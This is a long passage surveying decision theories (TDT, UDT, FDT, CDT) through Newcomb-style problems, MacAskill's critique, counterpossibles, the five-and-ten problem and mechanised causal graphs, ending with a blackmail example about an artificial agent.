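A test from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper supports this comparison without relying on TDT's counterfactual. A CDT agent would gladly bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but as Yudkowsky and Soares describe the test, it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because this wouldn't improve its chances of avoiding cancer. We can apply the test to the three predictors:

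- With the simulator, binding itself to one-boxing raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000.
- With the trait reader, it costs the agent $1,000 and gains nothing.
- With the copier, it helps only if the earlier forecaster used a simulation and the agent binds itself before that forecast.

The test therefore groups the trait reader with the gene rather than the simulator, so comparing average winnings is a poor guide in both the trait-reader and gene cases.

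Defenders of TDT who accept two-boxing against the nationality predictor can't argue for one-boxing in the ordinary problem merely by pointing out that one-boxers are richer, since one-boxers are richer here too. They have to say that we should compare people of the same nationality. A two-boxer can reply that in the ordinary problem we should compare people whose boxes have the same contents. TDT's defenders can reasonably answer that the contents depend on the agent's output, while its nationality doesn't. But this answer relies on TDT's counterfactual, so the winnings aren't independent evidence for that counterfactual, and to that extent MacAskill is right about the theory's motivation.

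### Does a small change in the predictor flip the verdict?

MacAskill also argues that FDT's verdict can change abruptly. Suppose a physical process S, such as a lesion, both inclines people to one-box and puts money in their boxes. Nobody is predicting anything, so under FDT the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose S affects the money through another person, who looks at S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the agent a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will now favor one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction.

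He finds it arbitrary that this should matter so much, and asks about cases in between, where the other person only partly understands what she is doing. We could also leave her out and make S gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. In either sequence, he argues, some tiny physical change must switch the recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, denied that FDT changes its verdict when someone looks at S. In the simplest graph, S is upstream of the decision whether or not anyone looks at it, so FDT takes both boxes either way. Heighn, in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, also denies that the prediction depends on the agent's output here. Heighn adds that if it did, the problem would have changed from one like the smoking lesion to one like Newcomb's, and calling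 this an implausible discontinuity would achieve little.

TDT's graph supports the commenter if the observer only recognizes S as a sign of one-boxing, since she is then another trait reader. But if S is the complete state of the agent's brain, and she works out what a brain in that state will do, she is a simulator. Between these cases, an observer might follow some of the agent's reasoning and guess the rest. The commenter's reply is right about the example as MacAskill describes it, but it doesn't establish where in this range the verdict should change.

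Other commenters on the critique argued that abrupt changes in choice are normal. If the price of one hotel rises in tiny steps, a traveller will at some point switch to another, though by then she hardly cares which one she gets. This example doesn't explain MacAskill's sequence, where the value of an option seems to jump along with the choice. If the agent has been treating the box as 50% likely to be full, adding an arrow from its output to the prediction raises the value of one-boxing from $500,000 to $990,000 at once, while the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy stay the same.

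### An agent who isn't sure how the predictor works

One commenter suggested mixing the cases, so that the agent faces a smoking lesion problem with some probability and a Newcomb problem otherwise. This gives a better reply, because the value of each option then changes gradually with that probability.

The averaging that gave a threshold of about 0.1% for a 99% accurate predictor also works for other accuracies. Let r be the agent's credence that the predictor runs its computation, and let q be her accuracy if she does. If she doesn't, the agent treats the contents of the box as fixed, so that case adds the same amount to p₁ and p₂ and cancels out of their difference, which is r(2q − 1). The agent takes one box when r(2q − 1) exceeds 0.001, whatever it thinks a statistical predictor would have put in the box. With q at 99%, the results are as follows.

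| Credence r that the predictor runs the computation | Value of one-boxing minus value of two-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$510 |
| 0.1% | −$20 |
| 0.11% | $78 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 50% | $489,000 |
| 100% | $979,000 |

The agent's choice changes when r is about 0.102%, but at that point the two options are worth the same, as the two hotels are when the traveller switches. A less accurate simulation raises the threshold: r has to exceed 0.5% if q is 60%, and 10% if q is 50.5%.

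An agent that can't rule out a good simulation will therefore nearly always take one box, which limits the practical importance of MacAskill's "vast majority". But this result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the transparent box held $100,000 and the simulation were 99% accurate, the agent would take one box only if r were above about 10%. If the box held $500,000, r would have to be above about 51%.

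The calculation also assumes that the agent is uncertain about how the predictor works. MacAskill could remove that uncertainty by fully describing each predictor in his sequence. Then, unless a prediction's dependence on the agent's output comes in degrees, r is either 0 or 1 for each predictor, and the jump returns.

In some cases, the prediction's dependence on the agent's computation clearly comes in degrees. Suppose a predictor tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or read a trait the agent can't detect. She is 99% accurate however the coin is weighted, but the dependence, p₁ − p₂, rises smoothly from 0 to 0.98 as she becomes more likely to simulate. TDT can handle this predictor because the causal graph for each of her methods is known. It has no general way to calculate p₁ − p₂ for a predictor who only partly understands how the agent thinks.

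CDT is also sensitive to how a correlation arises. Demski pointed out in the comments on the critique that a coin could determine which of two causal structures is in place. Slightly adjusting the coin could then change CDT's recommendation while the evidence stayed the same. For example, a hidden mechanism might reset the contents of the box after the agent chooses. If r is the probability that the mechanism exists and q is its accuracy, a CDT agent takes one box under the same condition, when r(2q − 1) exceeds 0.001. A causal decision theorist therefore can't object to TDT just because its verdict changes while the predictor's accuracy doesn't.

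The causal decision theorist can still object that the existence of a hidden mechanism is a physical fact, while "the predictor runs the agent's computation" may not be. MacAskill thinks it isn't. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out each sum and then displays its negative. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill argues that only our interpretation of the symbols can decide between these descriptions, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation. There would then be no definite fact for the agent's credence r to be about.

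A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate each one's outputs into the other's, and that this is enough for the theory. If the agent's simulation answers in French, the agent can compare "one box" paired with "une boîte" against "two boxes" paired with "deux boîtes". We know to pair them this way because the predictor fills the opaque box when the simulation answers "une boîte". The problem doesn't specify a pairing when the predictor's model of the agent leaves out part of the agent's reasoning.

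## Do the theories that replaced it avoid the problem?

TDT's two successors are updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in 2009, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. In both, an agent still supposes that a computation has a certain output, but it uses its observations differently. This change removes several of TDT's two-boxing results.

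In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced UDT, the agent is a program S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The agent regards the world as a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. If it isn't sure which program that is, it considers a list of them. It then decides as follows:

1. Suppose that S returns a certain output on input X.
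2. Work out how each world program would then run. A program that calls S on X would receive this output, and so would a program that calls a different subroutine logically equivalent to S.
3. Repeat this for every possible output, and return the one with the highest expected utility.

A UDT agent never uses its input X to rule out any world programs. It can ignore programs in which nothing depends on its output for X, since they add the same amount to every option's expected utility, but the others keep the weight they had before it observed anything. This is why UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, while TDT refuses.

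This version of UDT chooses an output for one input at a time, so copies of an agent can fail to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and they win $10 only if they press different buttons. The copy that sees 1 has to guess what S returns on 2. If it thinks the two buttons are equally likely, it has no reason to prefer either. A tie-breaking rule such as "press the left one" then makes both copies press the same button and win nothing.

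McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later version in which the agent chooses a whole policy f, a mapping from every possible input to an output:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a way the world could run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E when it supposes that it implements f. The agent finds the best policy without using its input, then looks up what that policy returns on X. In the button game, the policy "left on 1, right on 2" wins the $10 for certain.

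FDT expresses similar ideas with a causal graph. An agent that has observed x picks the act a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the agent's utility, P its probabilities, and G its graph. "Do" is Pearl's intervention operator, and FDT(P, G, x) is the node for the output of the agent's own decision function on those inputs. The corresponding formula for CDT is E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). A CDT agent conditions on its observation x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to determine which node to set. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation that chooses whole policies, though they say the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

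### Which results change?

FDT's formula removes two of the ambiguities in TDT's. In TDT's formula, "this computation yields A" could refer to a single run of the computation. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out with Charles Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens. A CDT agent sets the token "my action is a", while an FDT agent sets the type, which covers every run. FDT's formula also omits "rest of universe", so it gives the agent no reason to hold the contents of the box fixed. But the formula still takes the graph as an input, and if the graph has no arrow from the decision function to the prediction, an FDT agent takes both boxes, just as a TDT agent would.

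Not updating makes a difference when the boxes are transparent. A TDT agent that was almost sure it would take both boxes could treat the visible million as evidence of a mistaken prediction and take both. UDT and FDT agents don't update on the million, so they take one box whatever they expected to do. In the pi-digit problem, they don't infer the digit from the full box and their choice, so they take one box there too.

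The change also helps twins whose inputs differ. Suppose two copies of a program play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and neither knows beforehand which room it will be in. An agent that updates on seeing red and treats the program's output for "blue" as a separate computation will defect, because that is better by 1 whatever the other copy does. An updateless agent compares policies:

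- Cooperating in both rooms gives 2.
- Cooperating in only one gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 1.5.
- Defecting in both gives 1.

It therefore cooperates in both rooms.

| Problem | How TDT comes to take both boxes | What UDT and FDT do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boxes | It sets one run of the computation, or holds the contents of the box fixed | Take one box, if the prediction depends on the function's output |
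| Transparent boxes | It treats the million as a sign of a mistaken prediction | Take one box |
| Pi-digit problem | It infers the digit from its choice and the full box | Take one box, if nothing else links the digit to the choice |
| Agent simulates predictor | It works out the forecast and holds it fixed | UDT can still take both; FDT has no rule for which way the arrow runs |
| Predictor who reads a trait | The forecast doesn't depend on its output | Take both boxes |

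The last two results remain because neither comes from an observation. In the first of these, the agent calculates the forecast. In the second, the forecast has no connection with the agent's function, and many defenders of FDT accept that result, as they did in reply to MacAskill. The "if" in the rows for the ordinary boxes and the pi-digit problem is harder to remove because it concerns what depends on the function's output.

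### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A deterministic function has only one output for each input. If FDT(P, G, x) is in fact "two-box", this is as much a mathematical truth as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. An agent that asks what would happen if the output were "one-box" is supposing something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals doesn't help here, because the "if" part is true in no possible world, and Lewis counts any such counterfactual as trivially true. It would be true that if the agent one-boxed it would get $1,000,000, and also true that if it one-boxed it would get nothing.

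Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They first write the theory with an operator called "true", which takes a logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence is true. For example, it could give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. Since they don't know how to define this operator, they instead require a graph of the logical dependencies as an input. Pearl explained how to discover a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for logical dependence. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

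Dai's theory leaves the same gap. His agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to form beliefs about what would follow from each output, but Dai does not specify how it works, and he lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent has an easier task, since it only needs to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's output were different.

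But a mathematician who supposes that the conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is. The FDT agent in this version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, is almost certain that its function outputs "one-box", and it still has to work out what would happen if the output were "two-box". With a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, the agent could work out how confident to be in its output, but not necessarily which other facts to change when it supposes a different one.

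### The five-and-ten problem

If the world is a program that contains the agent, the agent could use proofs instead of counterfactuals. It would prove what follows from "I take one box" and from "I take both", then compare the results. The five-and-ten problem shows that this can fail even without a predictor.

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and how the bills work. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the following sentence, P:

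"If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

The agent can prove P by a roundabout argument:

1. Suppose that P is provable, and that the search is long enough to find the proof.
2. The agent then takes the $5, since P says that this pays more.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true simply because its "if" part is false.
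4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can establish this by examining its own code.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system such as Peano arithmetic that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P.
6. P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true, and the proof contains no mistake. But the second half of P is misleading, because someone who took the $10 bill would have $10. That conditional is true only because the agent relies on it.

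The same argument can be made for Newcomb's problem with the sentence "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000, and if I take one box, I get $0". An agent that acts on a proof of this sentence takes both boxes. A predictor who simulates the agent leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, and both halves of the sentence are true. Although the agent tries to trace every logical consequence of its choice, it values one-boxing at $0, like a causal decision theorist who is sure the box is empty.

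*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument only works for an agent built to look for one particular proof. "The agent proves P" might mean that a proof exists or that the agent's search finds it. The objection is fair for an agent that acts on the first pair of conditionals it proves. If it first proves that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and taking the $10 bill yields $10, it takes the $10. But searching for short proofs first doesn't guarantee that the agent finds this pair first. *Embedded Agency* points out that misleading proofs can be short too, and that they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

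### Can a better search avoid misleading proofs?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a good theory must choose policies and use logical counterfactuals, which change the output of every instance of the agent's algorithm. They examine two ways to supply these counterfactuals, a graph like FDT's and a search for proofs. The proof search doesn't require locating the agent's copies in advance, because any proof about a policy's consequences has to take them into account.

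The search starts with the best outcome and works down, as in the "agent simulates predictor" example. It stops at the first policy that can be proved in Peano arithmetic to lead to the outcome being considered. No computer could carry this out in full, since it requires knowing when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best policy rather than a practical program.

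With the two bills, the agent considers the $10 outcome first, finds a proof that taking the $10 bill leads to it, and takes that bill. There is also a general argument that such an agent won't be misled about itself. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the agent doesn't choose some policy, it could also prove that choosing this policy leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would then choose the policy because of that proof, which contradicts what Peano arithmetic proved.

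The protection disappears when the procedure evaluates a program other than the agent itself. Suppose we use it to find the best option for "const Low", a program that always outputs Low, when outputting High, Med or Low would yield 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Peano arithmetic proves that const Low doesn't output Med, so it also proves "if const Low outputs Med, it gets 3". The procedure may therefore pick Med, although High would yield more. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it isn't obvious that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterfactuals. Logical implication works for the agent itself because the agent acts on the proofs it finds.

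Making the agent unsure about the world doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty may give each counterfactual a definite value, but nothing guarantees that the value is reasonable.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same difficulty for agents based on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them over time. One attempted fix is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, which gives it evidence about actions it would otherwise never take. The corresponding fix for agents that search for proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that proved P could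 also prove that it won't take the $10 bill, since the bill is worth $10, not $0. The rule would then make it take the bill, contradicting the proof. So an agent that has consistent axioms and applies the rule first can't prove P.

Random exploration can lead back to two-boxing, though. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem many times and chooses at random 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees its usual choice but not the random ones.

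- If it usually takes both boxes, its random one-boxing always finds an empty box and pays $0.
- If it usually takes one box, its random two-boxing finds a full box and pays $1,001,000.

In both cases the agent learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If the predictor also foresees the random choices, the agent learns that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. With exploration, the answer depends on which of the agent's choices the predictor can foresee rather than on a question about logic.

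### Could the agent suppose something possible instead?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, raises three worries about counterpossibles. The first is that mathematicians suppose falsehoods only to derive contradictions from them. To prove there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and accept whatever follows. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, it would conclude that two-boxing leads to every outcome, including an empty box, a full box, and a box with a round square in it.

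The agent's probabilities might also become incoherent. When the agent supposes that its function has a different output from the actual one, it presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail the actual output. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT falls under a theorem of James Joyce's that derives expected utility from more basic constraints on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

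His remaining worry is that an agent who supposes that FDT outputs something different in one problem may be unable to hold FDT's output in another problem fixed, since "FDT outputs A in this problem" is a claim about every FDT agent everywhere. If it can't, it may choose an act because of what a different act would achieve in a different problem.

He illustrates how widely the supposition applies with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he values his own existence highly and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, so FDT recommends having them. As in the hitchhiker problem, the agent recomputes a fact he already knows, in this case that he was born.

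Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary claim that could be true or false, so the agent doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. Schwarz doesn't offer this as his own theory, since he would take both boxes.

In Newcomb's problem, this supposition works like setting the agent's "innards", one of Salamon's candidates. The agent takes one box if it supposes that it already had the disposition when the predictor examined it, and both boxes if it supposes only that it has the disposition now. The supposition must therefore specify when the agent had the disposition. It also doesn't cover a twin that wasn't modelled on the agent, because changing one twin's disposition has no physical effect on the other's. An agent could treat the supposition as evidence about its twin and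 cooperate, but by the same method, being the kind of person who chews gum would be evidence of having the gene.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes a similar proposal. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it immediately takes that action in this decision. The agent then picks the action of the copy it can prove does best. This works with the two bills because the copy that takes the $10 gets $10, and no conditional has a false "if" part. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulated the original agent, not the modified copies. Both copies therefore find the same amount in the opaque box, the copy that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more, and the agent two-boxes.

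Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. This variant has the same weakness. To one-box, the agent must also imagine that anyone predicting its actual function would predict as though that function behaved like the alternative. That again requires supposing that the actual function has an output it doesn't have.

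### Causation between decision rules

Schwarz argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares really mean that the agent would get a million if it took one box, then FDT is a special case of CDT as some of CDT's founders understood it. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) similarly treat FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule rather than an act and uses a logical notion of causation rather than a physical one.

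A mechanised causal graph adds a node to each ordinary variable for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the way the prediction comes about depends on this rule:

prediction ← prediction mechanism ← decision rule → decision

CDT sets the decision and conditions on what the agent has observed, while FDT sets the decision rule and doesn't condition on anything. The rule affects the prediction but the decision doesn't, so FDT takes one box and CDT takes both.

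The notion of causation matters for twins that run the same source code. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of the two decision rules, and setting one rule leaves the other alone:

agent's rule ← source code → twin's rule

In the logical graph, setting the agent's rule means changing what the code does wherever it runs, so the arrow goes directly from the agent's rule to the twin's:

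agent's rule → twin's rule

MacDermott and colleagues combine these choices to get six theories. An "updateful" theory conditions on observations and chooses a decision, while an "updateless" one chooses a decision rule without conditioning on them.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
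| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both box problems without logical causation. Choosing a rule without updating is enough when the predictor has examined the agent's rule, but logical causation is needed when the other agent is a twin. A causal decision theorist can still object that the agent is choosing now, and that its rule affected the prediction only in the past.

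TDT doesn't fit either "FDT" row exactly. Like updateful FDT, it starts from what the agent has observed, but it recomputes any observation that depends on the algorithm's output, so it can leave the $1,000 in the transparent box.

The graphs make the theories easy to compare but don't supply the missing counterfactual. To find out what acts cause, a researcher can assign acts at random to similar agents and record the results. MacDermott and colleagues know of no equivalent experiment for a logical intervention. They say FDT has an "epistemic problem" because we can't say, even in principle, how its followers could learn what they need to know. They think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute because it needs only correlations. It gives the same answers as FDT in their three problems but seems to disagree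 in cases like the smoking lesion, where FDT was supposed to improve on EDT.

### Later proposals

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) defines counterfactuals with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of background factors. To suppose an act, we replace its equation with a constant. This is Pearl's intervention written with equations, so applying it to the physical act in Newcomb's problem favours two-boxing, as CDT does. The method makes causal suppositions precise, but it doesn't determine which equations to change when the agent supposes a different output for a mathematical function.

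The model has a property called consistency, which means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else unchanged. Requiring this of logical counterfactuals too is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the misleading sentence in the five-and-ten problem. The agent in fact takes the $5, and the sentence correctly describes what happens when it does, but consistency doesn't constrain what would happen if the agent took the $10.

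Another approach treats UDT and FDT as advice about commitment instead of rational choice. The agent resolves once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to bind itself to do. Two-boxers already agree that it is beneficial to bind oneself before the prediction, so they can accept such a resolution without calling one-boxing rational. This eases the dispute over transparent boxes, but the agent still has to know which predictions its resolution affects.

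A blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein shows why this matters. A researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's original program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident, from studying the program, that the agent would pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse.

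If the agent reasons causally, it treats the behaviour of the program the researcher is studying as independent of what it does now. It sees no benefit in committing itself to refuse, so the researcher can blackmail it. If it reasons as UDT intends, it supposes that the program he is studying would make the same choice about rewriting itself, so it commits itself to refuse, and he never releases the virus. Both agents would make any commitment they thought worthwhile, but they disagree about whether the original program's choice would change along with their own.
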